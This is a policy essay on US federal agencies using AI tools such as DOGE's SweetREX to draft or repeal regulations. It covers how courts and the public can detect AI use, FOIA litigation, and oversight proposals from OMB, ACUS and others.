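Fewer people are entering the federal government to learn the work. It hired 116,912 new employees in 2025, down from 263,433 in 2024, and DeSilver found that the share of the workforce with less than two years of experience fell from 16.2% to 10.3%. The Partnership for Public Service reports that student trainee jobs also decreased significantly. Employees under 30 now make up 7.9% of the federal workforce, compared with 19.4% of the American labour force.

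The loss of skill is a prediction, and there are reasons to doubt it. Junior staff may learn a lot from correcting an AI draft, especially if they have to explain each correction to someone senior. They could also review far more drafts in a year than they could write. Agencies that hire contractors to draft regulations have faced a similar problem for decades, though Dooling and Potter think it has damaged them.

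A cautious agency could have its junior lawyers write the contested parts of some preambles without AI. It would lose some of the time that AI saves, and a short-staffed office would be tempted to drop the practice when work picked up.

### When the alternative is no analysis

Supporters of AI can reply that these criticisms compare AI with a fully staffed agency that no longer exists. If an office has lost a third of its staff, those who remain will not read every comment, with or without an LLM. Ascher, who is very sceptical of DOGE's plan, accepts that the next administration may find "a lot to do and fewer people and institutions to do it." He thinks even current LLMs can help with that work.

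AI could give an agency more time for judgment even after staff cuts. Suppose an office has 100 hours for each rule and spends 60 sorting comments and 40 deciding what to do about them. If it loses 30% of its staff, it has 70 hours per rule. Without AI, sorting still takes 60 hours, leaving only 10 for judgment. If an LLM cuts sorting to 10 hours, including the time to check its labels, the office has 60 hours for judgment, 50% more than before the cuts.

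A staff shortage is a much better argument for using AI to sort comments than for using it to choose which rules to repeal. When a statute sets a deadline for a new safety rule, an office without enough people has to work less carefully or miss the deadline, and AI may be the best option left. A repeal that no statute requires can wait. If HUD doesn't have the staff to examine 1,083 sections, it can examine 100 and leave the others in force until it can examine them too.

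Agency leaders also have more choices than their staff do. A department head who could hire more people has an alternative to AI that an employee with two colleagues and 50,000 comments to review does not. OPM itself attributes the shrinking workforce to "the administration's workforce reshaping initiatives", including the hiring freeze and deferred resignation. Hiring has picked up since the spring of 2026 but is still about a quarter below normal, according to Haddad.

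The benefit also depends on how leaders use the time AI saves. If the office in the example keeps its 30% cut but issues twice as many rules, each rule gets 35 hours. Ten go to sorting, which leaves 25 for judgment, down from 40 before AI. At DOT, Zerzan told his colleagues, "We're flooding the zone." In its slides, DOGE promised to free lawyers for "high-value work" but also advertised fifteen times the output.

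## Whether courts and the public can tell that AI was used

An agency with too few people to check its AI drafts is unlikely to admit it. Legal limits on AI drafting therefore matter only if outsiders can show that the agency used AI. In her forthcoming article *Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, Bridget Dooling argues that they usually can't. Legal Theory Blog published the article's abstract in September 2026.

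Anyone who wants to challenge a rule under the APA for improper use of AI must first know that AI drafted it. Agencies don't disclose this in individual rulemakings, and AI text can pass for an employee's. The public has never known who writes which parts of a regulation, or whether outside interests supplied some of the wording. Dooling thinks this secrecy might have been acceptable while people could reasonably assume that agencies controlled how their own rules were written. Contractors weakened that assumption, and she writes that AI "undermines it completely." Her argument would hold even if AI had written very few rules so far.

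Software meant to detect AI writing would not help much. Suppose agencies publish 3,000 rules in a year and AI drafted 300 of them. A detector that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 240 AI-drafted rules and 135 that people wrote, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong. These numbers are invented. Detectors may well do worse on preambles than on most text, because agency lawyers follow a standard format and reuse old passages. Even a correct flag wouldn't show a judge whether an official had thought about the rule.

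Mistakes sometimes reveal that AI was used. Skerry quotes a lawsuit that cites news reports of the health department and the Food and Drug Administration relying on false information from AI. Models fabricate less as they improve, so AI-written drafts will become harder to spot.

### The presumption of regularity

Challengers who suspect an agency used AI face the presumption of regularity, which Kranz (2025), in *When Government Gets It Right*, describes as the assumption that the government "follows the rules and tells the truth." Judges apply it to an agency's account of its procedure, the evidence it considered and its reasons, but not to whether the rule is lawful. A judge may therefore reject the agency's reading of a statute and still accept its statement that the secretary considered the comments.

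The Supreme Court said in *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926) that courts presume officials have properly done their duties unless there is clear evidence otherwise. Proof that staff used an LLM would not be enough to overcome this presumption of regularity, because the APA doesn't forbid it. A challenger would need evidence that somebody skipped a duty, such as an email showing that the official approved the rule without learning what it said, or a preamble that replies to comments nobody sent. An invented citation would be weaker evidence, because it may show only that nobody checked one source. The best evidence is usually in the agency's own files, and courts seldom let challengers search them without strong signs of misconduct.

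The presumption is reasonable because judges cannot hold a trial on how every rule came about, and most officials presumably do what the law requires. But it is partly a guess about how agencies behave, and LLMs have made part of that guess less reliable. Before LLMs, a detailed 300-page preamble was decent evidence that somebody had worked through the problem, since there was no other way to produce one.

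Some courts had begun to trust the government less for other reasons. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's DOJ Losing Court Fights Over DOGE, Musk Secrecy* reports that government lawyers acknowledged that a revelation undermined what they had told a court about why DOGE needed access to Social Security data. In the abstract of a forthcoming article on the presumption of regularity under Trump, the law professor Darrell Miller accuses the president of removing the barriers that kept the White House out of the Justice Department's work (Legal Theory Blog, *Miller on the Presumption of Regularity During Regime Change*, 2026). Courts depend on that department's lawyers for an honest account of what agencies did. Still, false statements about DOGE are weak evidence of dishonesty about an ordinary aviation rule, and a judge who dropped the presumption for a whole administration would look partisan.

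Dooling's own answer concerns who may write an agency's reasons for a rule. In the abstract, she accepts that AI and other outside helpers can legitimately assist with rulemaking, but she calls policy decisions "human terrain" and doubts that the APA and current doctrine can keep AI out of them. *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, her earlier post, argues that officials who have a duty to give reasons breach it if they let a lobbyist, a contractor or a machine write those reasons. Editing a machine's draft does not cure the breach, she argues, because a busy editor is too likely to accept the draft's framing. In her view, a cabinet secretary need not write the rule personally, since it is the work of the whole agency, but the agency's own people must write it.

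Dooling's line would let courts ask only who wrote the preamble, rather than measure how much thought went into a rule. But outsiders cannot detect authorship, so the line would depend on agencies reporting it truthfully. It is also stricter than current law, because courts have let agencies rely heavily on consultants. And some staff might think harder about an AI draft they distrust than about one they wrote from an old template.

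### What outsiders can find out

The AI use case inventories are the only routine disclosure. Congress required them in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, and they must cover planned uses as well as current ones. Ascher notes in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that the Treasury's inventory lists a tool that can find regulations to rescind and draft the documents. But a lawsuit has to challenge a particular rule, and the inventories list tools without identifying the rules they were used on. A reader of the Treasury's entry can't tell which of its repeals, if any, came from the tool.

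An omission, such as SweetREX's absence from HUD's inventory, is even harder to interpret. HUD may have tried the tool and dropped it, never adopted it, or used it without listing it. Only the last would clearly break the law, and the inventory would look the same in all three cases.

The rulemaking record should, in theory, show more about an agency's use of AI. Courts have long read the APA to require agencies to disclose the "critical factual material" behind a proposal, including assumptions and data. Ascher, in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, argues that this duty could extend to AI, but concedes that it may not cover every use. Internal drafts usually stay out of the record, so AI use is more likely to appear there if the tool supplied data than if it wrote text.

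Ascher suggests using public comments to ask agencies about their use of AI. His organisation, Governing for Impact, did this in a comment on OPM's Schedule Policy/Career proposal, which would remove job protections from some career officials. It asked whether OPM had used AI and, if so, which product, what prompts staff had entered, what output they had received, how they had checked it and whether anyone outside the agency was involved. Ascher thinks an agency probably has to give a reasoned response to a comment that makes legal and policy arguments for disclosure.

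Anyone can ask an agency whether it used AI while the agency can still change the rule, and asking takes little effort. The agency may reply that the law does not require it to say, and outsiders cannot easily check a denial given without evidence. A false denial would be risky, though, because it would be published in the Federal Register, and a leaked prompt could later give challengers the clear evidence they need.

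Leaks have revealed more than any official source, including DOGE's plan to delete half of all regulations and DOT's plan to draft with Gemini, but they seldom identify a specific rule. The unpublished aviation rule is an exception, but it is known only through one staff member "briefed on the matter", according to Salon's *Trump administration plans to write regulations using AI* (2026), a republication of ProPublica's report. That account falls far short of clear evidence. Leaks also come from employees who object to what they see, so outsiders will hear least from offices where everyone is happy with the tool or afraid to speak.

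Plaintiffs can obtain the prompts themselves through litigation, as they did in the humanities grants case. They already knew the government had cancelled their grants, and they could point to signs that the official record was incomplete. Someone who only suspects that an LLM wrote a preamble has much less evidence to show a judge.

### The freedom-of-information suits

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request government records without first proving misconduct. FOIA requests produced the SweetREX papers, which are still the most detailed account of an AI tool for rulemaking. Reporters wrote about the papers in 2026, at least half a year after DOGE presented the tool.

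The law gives agencies 20 business days to respond to a records request. A person who filed a request the day a proposal appeared and received the reply on the deadline would have about two days left of a 30-day comment period. Some statutes, including the Clean Air Act, allow only 60 days to sue over a final rule. Agencies are often much slower than the law allows. In a separate suit over DOGE's records, the White House budget office (OMB) missed a deadline because of the government shutdown and then planned to release 500 pages a month, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Oversight v. U.S. Department of Government Efficiency*.

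Two groups have sued specifically over AI in rulemaking. Democracy Forward sued OPM, HUD, OMB and the General Services Administration (GSA) on 1 October 2025. It says GSA took a central role by giving agencies a set of AI tools to try out. The suit covers five requests from June to August 2025. One sought AI inputs and outputs for Schedule F, the earlier name of the OPM policy that Governing for Impact had asked about.

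In its answer, OPM's *Democracy Forward Foundation v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2026), the government admits that the agencies had not decided any of the five requests when the group sued, but denies that they withheld anything improperly. It also argues that the law exempts some records from release, and that a request may be too burdensome or too vague. These are standard defences, so they reveal little about whether the agencies used AI. Skerry reported in May 2026 that court records showed the case as unresolved.

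The other group is the National Student Legal Defense Network (Student Defense), which has sued the Education Department several times. Its page *Oversight of the use of AI in Federal Rulemaking* lists a suit from 16 September 2025 about a rule on student loan forgiveness and another from 2 October about AI and public comments more generally, but gives no outcome for either. The page refers to the department's "alleged use" of AI to review and answer comments. The group's *Complaint* (2025) in the October case is more cautious, citing reports that agencies "may use" AI for this and saying the group wants to learn whether the department does.

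Student Defense sent the department two more requests about AI in rulemaking in February 2026. By June it had received no response and sued again, according to Student Defense (2026). Its chief counsel, Dan Zibel, accused the department of "stonewalling", though a short-staffed records office could also explain the lack of response. Students still don't know whether the department used software to read their comments.

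Winning such a suit may not produce the most important documents. FOIA's fifth exemption lets agencies withhold internal deliberations, and OMB invoked it in another Democracy Forward case, according to *Democracy Forward Foundation v. Office of Management and Budget* (O'Hara, Price and Martire, 2025). An agency could claim the same protection for a lawyer's conversation with a chatbot about a draft. FOIA also covers only existing records, so it does not help if the agency did not save the conversation.

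### Arguments over routine disclosure

If none of these sources reliably shows whether AI was used on a particular rule, the obvious remedy is for agencies to disclose their use of it. One objection is that agencies don't disclose their use of word processors or research assistants. Readers of a preamble don't learn which lawyer wrote it or what databases the lawyer searched, and they judge its reasons on their merits. On this view, requiring disclosure only for AI would hold a careful lawyer who uses an LLM to a higher standard than a careless lawyer who doesn't.

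The comparison with a word processor fails when the software suggests the policy or the reasons. A research assistant is a closer match, but an assistant works for the agency and can explain the reasoning behind a memo to a supervisor or, in rare cases, a court. The comparison with contractors is the hardest for supporters of disclosure to answer, because agencies do not have to reveal what contractors wrote either. Dooling would presumably answer that failing to require that disclosure was already a mistake.

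Agencies also have a serious argument for keeping drafts private. Staff need to be able to try out bad ideas and raise doubts without having them cited later in a legal brief. Privacy matters especially when staff use AI carefully, as Ascher recommends, and ask the model for the best objections to a proposal. If agencies had to publish every exchange, challengers could quote the objections as the agency's admissions, and lawyers would tell staff to stop asking for them.

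That is a reason to protect the contents of a conversation with an LLM, at least while the output only informs somebody's thinking, but it is a weak reason to hide that an agency used an LLM or what the agency used it for. An agency could say that software sorted the comments and staff wrote the replies, and this would not reveal what any employee thought.

A third worry is that disclosure would invite lawsuits over harmless uses. A challenger with a weak case could focus on a mention of ChatGPT, and the agency would spend months defending its use of AI to check grammar. Voluntary disclosure makes this worse because only the agencies that disclose take on the risk. Agencies might respond to a broad duty to disclose by putting the same sentence about AI in every document, and readers would then learn nothing from it.

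These objections are convincing for spelling, formatting, translation and searches whose results staff read themselves. If the agency could defend the rule from the record without the model's output, the public loses little by not knowing that AI was used.

They are much less convincing when the rule depends on the output, such as an LLM's count of the comments for and against a proposal. If commenters knew how the agency had produced the count, a trade association could check whether the tool had categorized its comment correctly. The same applies to forecasts of costs and benefits. The Center for Progressive Reform points out that SweetREX ran mainly on Google's Gemini, so the government is unlikely to fully understand how the model was trained. The agency can still disclose its prompts and test results.

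Most of the objections to disclosure also don't apply when an agency uses AI to select rules for repeal, because a word processor doesn't recommend which regulations to delete. The public could comment more usefully on a repeal if it knew that a tool had compared the section with the statute without using the original preamble.

AI-written preambles and replies to comments are the most disputed case. Jones and Ünel's view of the courts suggests that authorship matters little if the published reasons are sound, because anyone can read and attack them. But Aida's warning also applies, because a published reply no longer shows that anybody considered the comment. Disclosure would help challengers identify which rules to ask about, though it would not prove that an official had failed to think. An agency that falsely denied using AI would risk losing the presumption that protects it.

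## Rules proposed to keep officials in charge

The closest thing agencies have to a binding rule on AI in rulemaking is a White House memo that doesn't mention drafting regulations. ACUS has given agencies more specific but nonbinding advice. Advocates and scholars want agencies to label AI-written documents, verify them in full, buy software on different terms, or keep some decisions away from AI. These proposals can be compared by what triggers each duty, who must carry it out, and what happens if nobody does, though most are weakest on enforcement.

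### The White House memo on high-impact AI

OMB, the White House budget office that includes OIRA, sets the rules for agencies' use of AI, mainly in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo known as M-25-21. It replaced a Biden administration memo in April 2025, and its main purpose is to get agencies to adopt AI faster. It applies to independent regulators such as the CFPB as well as cabinet departments.

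OMB requires safeguards only for "high-impact" AI. It defines this as AI whose output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on something OMB lists, such as civil rights, health and safety, or access to housing or credit. OMB also presumes 15 kinds of use to be high-impact, including traffic control, medical diagnosis and decisions on benefits. Rule drafting is not among them, but the list is not exhaustive, so rule drafting would still be high-impact if it met the definition.

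A rule on aircraft maintenance has a binding effect on safety, but it is harder to tell whether the AI's output is a principal basis for the rule. When SweetREX marked a section for deletion and supplied the reason, and a reviewer only selected AGREE, the output was surely a principal basis for that recommendation. The reviewer's presence does not change this, because OMB treats a use as potentially high-impact with or without human oversight. A lawyer's use of Gemini to tidy a paragraph clearly falls outside the definition of high-impact use.

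DOT's plan falls between these cases. If the secretary chooses a policy and Gemini writes 200 pages to explain it, the department can say that the rule was based on the secretary's choice and Gemini only wrote the explanation. OMB accepts that AI can be part of a high-impact process without its output being a principal basis for the decision. But the definition requires only "a" principal basis, so a rule could rest on both the secretary's choice and the model's analysis. Agencies can therefore apply the safeguards to rule drafting under this wording, but they also have a reasonable argument for not doing so.

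The memo M-25-21 does not cover regulatory actions that set law or policy for AI use outside the government, such as rules about AI companies. This exclusion does not exempt the software an agency uses to write a rule about, for example, lorries.

Agencies can also leave rule drafting out of the high-impact category without explaining why. For the 15 listed uses, an official who thinks the safeguards should not apply must tell the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary. OMB does not require this for unlisted uses such as rule drafting. The chief AI officer can overrule the official and declare a use high-impact at any time, but at DOT an acting officer would have had to contradict the general counsel to do so.

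If a use is high-impact, the agency has to do the following:

- test the tool before deploying it
- write an impact assessment that compares the tool with the existing process and covers its data, costs and risks
- have somebody in the agency who did not help develop the tool review the assessment, and have an official sign to accept the risk
- train the people who use the tool and monitor how it performs
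- provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases"
- offer human review and appeals to people affected, and take feedback from users and the public, where appropriate

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices. An agency that does not comply must stop using the tool.

The testing requirement would help rulemaking the most. It applies even when a vendor keeps its model secret, because OMB tells agencies in that position to query the model and examine the answers. HUD would have had to find out how often SweetREX misread statutes before relying on it. The impact assessment would also have required someone outside the project to review DOGE's estimate of the hours saved.

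The oversight requirement is much vaguer. OMB sets no minimum time for a review, and it doesn't say whether reviewers must write reasons or whether a form may favour one answer. A Notice & Comment post about government contracts warns that time pressure can lead software meant to support a decision to make it instead, leaving a record with conclusions but no analysis of the trade-offs. A HUD manager could have described the SweetREX spreadsheet as human oversight without breaking any specific instruction in the memo.

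OMB designed its appeals requirement for decisions about individuals. Somebody who loses a benefit can ask a person to review the case, but people affected by a repeal can only comment, petition or sue, which they could already do. OMB also wants trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to accept the risk of an AI tool. That may be sensible for software, but an agency shouldn't confuse it with the decision to issue a rule, which a statute usually gives to a top official.

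Two exceptions weaken the safeguards further. One exempts pilot programmes that are limited in scale and duration and certified by the chief AI officer. The agency should still follow the safeguards where practicable and let people who interact with the tool opt out when possible. This exception suits a chatbot trial but not the repeal of a regulation, because the repeal remains in force after the pilot ends and the people the regulation protected cannot opt out. A sensible reading would let an agency test a tool on old rules as a pilot but not publish the results as a proposal.

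The chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard after finding in writing that it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency with 60 days to list its deletions might claim such an impediment. It would have to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, renew it every year and publish a summary. Outsiders would then learn that the tool existed, which they could not learn from HUD's inventory.

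OMB can ask for evidence of compliance, but the memo gives the public no rights, so a court would not strike down a rule just because the agency skipped the tests. Challengers might be able to cite the memo to show what a careful agency does. Enforcement therefore depends on OMB, which has told agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and works for a president who wants rules repealed quickly. A future OMB could enforce the same text much more strictly, or withdraw it as easily as the current OMB withdrew the previous memo.

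### Later instructions from OMB and the National Archives

M-25-21 also required agencies to write their own policies on generative AI by the end of December 2025. An agency could use its policy to specify which parts of a rule staff may draft with an LLM. That would be quicker than waiting for OMB to set limits, but the limits would differ between agencies, and the leaders who set them could remove them.

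OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report their AI uses and waivers every year, along with consolidated information on certain widely used commercial AI. The consolidated information could hide the use of AI to draft rules, because a report that staff have a general-purpose chatbot reveals little about whether a lawyer used it to write a preamble.

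The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), issued on 21 August, may be the most useful recent document. It covers how agencies should decide whether AI inputs (which would include prompts), outputs and audit trails are federal records. It sets no policy on how agencies should use AI, but freedom-of-information requests and an agency's defence in court both depend on what the agency has kept. If agencies treat the prompts behind a rule as records, several of the other proposals become much easier to enforce.

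### What ACUS recommends

ACUS began with a general statement on AI, Statement 20, in December 2020. *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021), the ACUS notice that published it, lists the issues agencies should consider, including transparency, bias, procurement, oversight and "decisional authority". According to the notice, neither the statement nor the recommendations published with it are binding.

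The advice most relevant to SweetREX is in ACUS's *Using Algorithmic Tools in Retrospective Review of Agency Rules* (2023). ACUS asks agencies to train the staff who use such tools and to make sure decision-makers "carefully assess the output before relying on it". If the analysis will influence a new rulemaking, the agency should disclose that it used the tool and explain how the tool contributed to the decision to start the rulemaking. A repeal is a rulemaking, so an agency following this advice would tell the public in its proposal that software had picked the section for repeal.

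ACUS endorsed these tools only for simpler searches, such as finding redundant rules and typing errors. It left out harder tasks, such as identifying rules to eliminate to "reduce regulatory burdens", because their risks and benefits were still unclear. Three of DOGE's nine criteria required that kind of judgment. Supporters of SweetREX therefore can't cite ACUS as endorsing the most important part of what the tool did, though ACUS did not condemn that use.

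ACUS's *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) covers inspections, audits and prosecutions rather than rulemaking, but its approach to notice would transfer well. ACUS recommends that when an agency tells a company about an action against it, the agency say whether an algorithmic tool "provided a meaningful basis" for that action. It also recommends that agencies list such tools on their websites and give people a way to complain about them. ACUS notes that the Biden-era memo included notice of AI use among the practices for AI that affected people's rights. M-25-21's required practices do not include such notice, so ACUS now recommends more notice than the White House requires.

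ACUS staff see the enforcement recommendation as consistent with OMB's 2025 memos. Kazia Nowacki, ACUS's deputy research director, writes in *The Perils and Promise of AI in Regulatory Enforcement*, published in The Regulatory Review, that agencies should keep looking to ACUS for guidance as their tools become more advanced. However, most of ACUS's advice on rulemaking predates tools that can draft a whole rule.

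That may change. In April 2026 ACUS advertised for consultants to study how agencies process public comments, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026). It has since asked the public for ideas on how agencies should collect, share and answer comments, according to PolicyRisk's *Feds Adopt Tips to Make Bureaucracy Slightly Less Clunky* (2026). The deadline is 28 December 2026, so a recommendation is unlikely before 2027. ACUS would help agencies by saying how large a sample of comments staff should read themselves and how to look for rare objections. In 2026 ACUS also adopted advice on drafting preambles, according to Bureauify, though its purpose was to respond to changes in how courts review rules.

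An older ACUS idea, also in the 2021 notice, could give all this advice more force. ACUS recommends that agencies publish "rules on rulemakings", which set out the procedure they will follow when they write regulations. It suggests that these cover how the agency handles comments and which internal approvals a rule needs, and that agencies decide in advance who may waive a step. An agency could add a requirement that a named lawyer check any AI-drafted preamble against the record before it goes to OIRA. As ACUS points out, publishing such a rule would not by itself make it enforceable in court. But staff could cite it to a superior who wanted to skip the check, who would then have to waive it openly or break the agency's published procedure.

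### Labels and full verification

Public Citizen wants disclosure to cover much more than ACUS does. Skerry would require agencies to disclose when, how and which AI they use in rulemaking, and to clearly label any document that AI produced "in whole or in part". People would have to verify the AI's work. Agencies would also publish reports comparing their AI systems with human alternatives, name a person the public can contact about technical errors, and stop using systems with documented safety problems. She includes xAI's Grok among those systems.

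The wording of each proposal's trigger determines which uses of AI it covers. If an official changed a rule after reading an LLM's summary of the comments, Public Citizen's proposal would require the agency to disclose that it had used AI. A test like the one ACUS uses for enforcement would also cover the summary if it gave the official a meaningful basis for the change. OMB's safeguards would apply only if the summary was a principal basis for the rule, which the agency would probably deny. If a lawyer used the same model to shorten a sentence, only Public Citizen's disclosure requirement would apply. Such a broad requirement encourages uninformative boilerplate disclosures.

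ACUS's middle wording is probably the best of these for a disclosure rule, because it covers AI that shaped the decision and leaves out proofreading. Agencies would still argue about what "meaningful" means, so a list of examples would help, starting with using AI to select rules for repeal.

Public Citizen asks for "enforceable guardrails", but its list doesn't specify who would enforce them or what penalty an agency would face. Its requirement that AI-assisted decisions comply with the APA is already enforceable. Ascher's organisation, Governing for Impact, relies more on the APA. *Legal Guardrails*, its 2025 paper that Skerry quotes, argues, as Ascher and Lewis do, that the APA may already require agencies to explain their prompts and checks. If so, a court could set aside a rule if the agency did not explain them.

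The paper relies on two parts of the APA, which would require disclosure at different times. If the duty to disclose comes from notice and comment, the agency must describe its use of AI in the proposed rule. If it comes only from the ban on arbitrary rules, the agency could wait until the final rule or even until somebody sued. Earlier disclosure would be far more useful because public commenters could still persuade the agency to correct a bad prompt. No court has yet adopted either version for LLMs, so a cautious agency would follow the stricter one and others would probably wait.

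The comparison reports may be the most valuable item on Public Citizen's list, and they are among the least intrusive because an agency would not have to reveal anybody's draft. It would publish how often the tool and agency staff each mislabelled comments, how long each took, and what happened as a result. The reports would also test Skerry's own claim that checking the work takes longer than doing it by hand.

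### Changing how the government buys AI

Only the vendor knows some of what an agency might disclose. In *FAR from the APA*, published in Notice & Comment, James Goodwin and Arvind Salem of the Center for Progressive Reform argue that the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) stops agencies from getting that information.

Agencies mostly buy AI under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which covers commercial products. A 1994 law requires them to look for a suitable commercial product and buy it if there is one, on much the same terms as other customers. An agency can ask for more information than a private company would get, but the vendor can refuse, so the agency can't insist on seeing the training data, the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) or audit logs.

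Goodwin and Salem think this conflicts with the APA. A commercial model is trained on internet text, some of it racist or sexist, and may reproduce those biases. If it does, an agency that adopts its output unknowingly relies on the kind of improper factor that *State Farm* forbids. They conclude that agencies and courts need at least some information on how the model was trained.

They propose that agencies buy AI for rulemaking under Part 15, which lets an agency negotiate its own terms, including access for auditors. They accept that this would be slower, but doubt that OMB memos can achieve the same thing, because a memo binds a vendor only once an agency puts its requirements in a contract. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed a standard clause that would bind vendors directly. The clause covered control of data, American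 sourcing and "woke" outputs, among other things. Technology companies objected that it was vague and threatened their intellectual property.

Access to training data would help less than Goodwin and Salem suggest. A lawyer who learned that Gemini was trained on a racist forum would still not know whether the forum affected its advice on one housing regulation. The lawyer would learn more by changing a detail in the input, such as the group a commenter belongs to, and seeing whether the output changes. Agencies can do that without the vendor's help, and OMB already accepts this sort of test. Audit logs are more useful than training data because they record staff prompts and the model's output, but an agency can often keep its own logs.

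Vendors already have to give agencies some information about the LLMs they sell them. In December 2025, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* set conditions for buying LLMs, mainly to keep "woke AI" out of government. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, the memo bans no particular model but requires vendors to say how theirs was built, trained and modified. Jakub Kraus explains that agencies may in some cases also ask about system prompts, safety filters and tests for bias. Agencies had to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026, and the memo expires after two years.

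A vendor's system prompt is worth knowing about when a model drafts a preamble, because hidden instructions can affect which arguments the model emphasises. The memo doesn't require vendors to hand over weights or full training data. It also doesn't apply to models that an agency gets under a free, open-source licence, though OMB says agencies should examine those before using them.

A vendor that breaks a contract can lose it, so purchasing terms carry a clearer penalty than most of the other proposals. But these terms bind only the vendor, so an official who accepts a model's draft without reading it does not violate them.

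### What Congress could require

Congress could turn any of these proposals into law, but the bill before it, H.R. 67, would mostly do the opposite. Besides bringing AI into the review of existing rules, the bill would let an agency head order a review of any regulation, according to Skerry. She objects that it encourages agencies to weaken rules to reduce costs for business and does not address rules that need strengthening.

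The bill would at least give retrospective review with AI a basis in statute, which SweetREX lacked. Congress could also add safeguards. For example, it could require the official who signs a repeal to certify which tool selected the rule, who reviewed the selection and how often that person had disagreed with the tool. A false certificate would be strong evidence against the agency in court. Without requirements like these, a new law could be as little help to challengers as the AI inventories are.

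### Treating the model like an agency

Congress has long had to supervise agencies that know more than it does. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, asks whether the law that controls those agencies could also control AI systems. He writes about governing AI itself, such as how to set the level of risk at which a company must test a model more thoroughly. But his suggestions apply just as well to an official who uses an LLM to write a rule, because the official must supervise the model as Congress supervises an agency.

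Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its decisions, and it must speak clearly before an agency can settle a question of major importance. Under a proposal modeled on these limits, an official would give an AI model written instructions for a limited task and keep the major choices. The model would have to give reasons and take account of public comments, and an accountable person would accept or reject the result. Caputo suggests that on some subjects, such as autonomous weapons, people may need to write the rules themselves or closely direct the AI that writes them.

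The comparison is limited because the intelligible principle test permits nearly everything. The Supreme Court last struck down a statute for failing it in 1935, and DOGE's nine criteria and 8,000 words of prompts would surely have passed. The rule on major questions would do more to keep officials in charge, because someone would have to identify the important choices in a regulation before the model started drafting.

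Requiring the model to give reasons is also of limited use, because staff often can't confirm that the stated reasons are the real ones. Caputo hopes that researchers will learn to inspect a model's workings well enough to check its reasons, which would give people more insight into an AI system than they have into an official's mind. That is possible, but a rule can't rely on it today. He calls his analysis preliminary and offers no formal tests for when to delegate.

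He also does not settle who would enforce these limits. Courts oversee agencies on behalf of Congress, but no court reviews how an official instructs a chatbot. Until one does, the idea works best as a habit that careful officials could adopt now.

### Models from other governments

Canada has some of the most developed rules. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a federal department must complete a questionnaire about a system's risks before using the system, and publish the result. The questionnaire score places the system at one of four risk levels, and at the two highest a person must make the final decision. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that issued the directive, can impose consequences on departments that ignore it. But the directive covers administrative decisions about particular people and businesses, such as visas and benefits, so a department would not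 need to complete the questionnaire before using an LLM to draft a regulation.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act describes human oversight more precisely than OMB does. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Public bodies that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. Once these duties apply, companies that break them can face large fines, while each member state decides how far to fine its own public authorities. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes decisions on public benefits and some work for judges, but not drafting regulations.

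In July 2025 Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered the use of an AI tool to scan the state's regulations and guidance for conflicts with statutes, redundant provisions and wording that could be simpler. Apart from the search for simpler wording, this is close to what ACUS endorsed in 2023. The tool finds provisions that may need changing, but an agency still has to amend its regulations under state law. Virginia's programme is therefore a reasonable model for finding outdated rules, but it offers little guidance on how officials should review a draft that AI has written.

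The British consultation tools may be the best working example for rulemaking, although they handle only the comments. The UK Department for Transport requires staff to justify every theme on the final list. This rule governs how people review AI output and, unlike Canada's directive and Article 14, it applies to policymaking.

### Testing the proposals on HUD and the humanities grants

SweetREX and the humanities grants make good test cases because much is known about what people did. The estimates below assume somebody followed each arrangement in full. They also assume three hours to check a section of a regulation, half an hour to read a grant application, and 50 separate proposals to repeal parts of HUD's 1,083 sections.

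Under OMB's safeguards, two lawyers at HUD would each judge 100 sections without seeing the tool's answers. This would take 600 hours, and the assessment and independent review would take another 100. The test would have required no extra reading for the grants, because NEH staff had already rated them themselves. Under Caputo's approach, a senior official would spend two hours on each of HUD's proposals or five minutes on each grant.

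| Arrangement | Would it have changed HUD's workflow? | Would it have changed the grant cancellations? | Extra staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB's high-impact safeguards | Yes, if HUD had classed SweetREX as high-impact | Only if somebody could have made DOGE comply | 700 hours at HUD, 100 for the grants |
| ACUS's 2023 advice | It would have changed the published proposals more than the choice of sections | Not covered | 100 hours at HUD |
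| Skerry's verification | Yes | Not covered | 3,250 hours at HUD |
| Negotiated contracts | Very little | No | Months of delay, but few hours for rule writers |
| H.R. 67 | No | Not covered | None |
| Caputo's limits on delegation | Yes | Yes, if DOGE had accepted them | 100 hours at HUD, 120 for the grants, all senior |
| Canada's directive | Not covered | Yes, at the two highest levels | 700 hours for the grants |

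OMB's safeguards would have been the best use of HUD's time, because managers could have used a measured error rate to decide whether the remaining sections needed a full check. But HUD did not yet have to follow them when DOGE presented SweetREX in July 2025, nine months before the deadline for documenting the safeguards. Public Citizen's verification would have caught more mistakes but taken more than four times as long, and at HUD's pace, DOGE could not have carried out the project as planned.

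Negotiated contracts score badly in both cases because government employees caused most of the trouble, and information from Google or OpenAI would not have changed that. DOGE wrote SweetREX's prompts and made deletion the default, and Fox wrote the question he asked ChatGPT.

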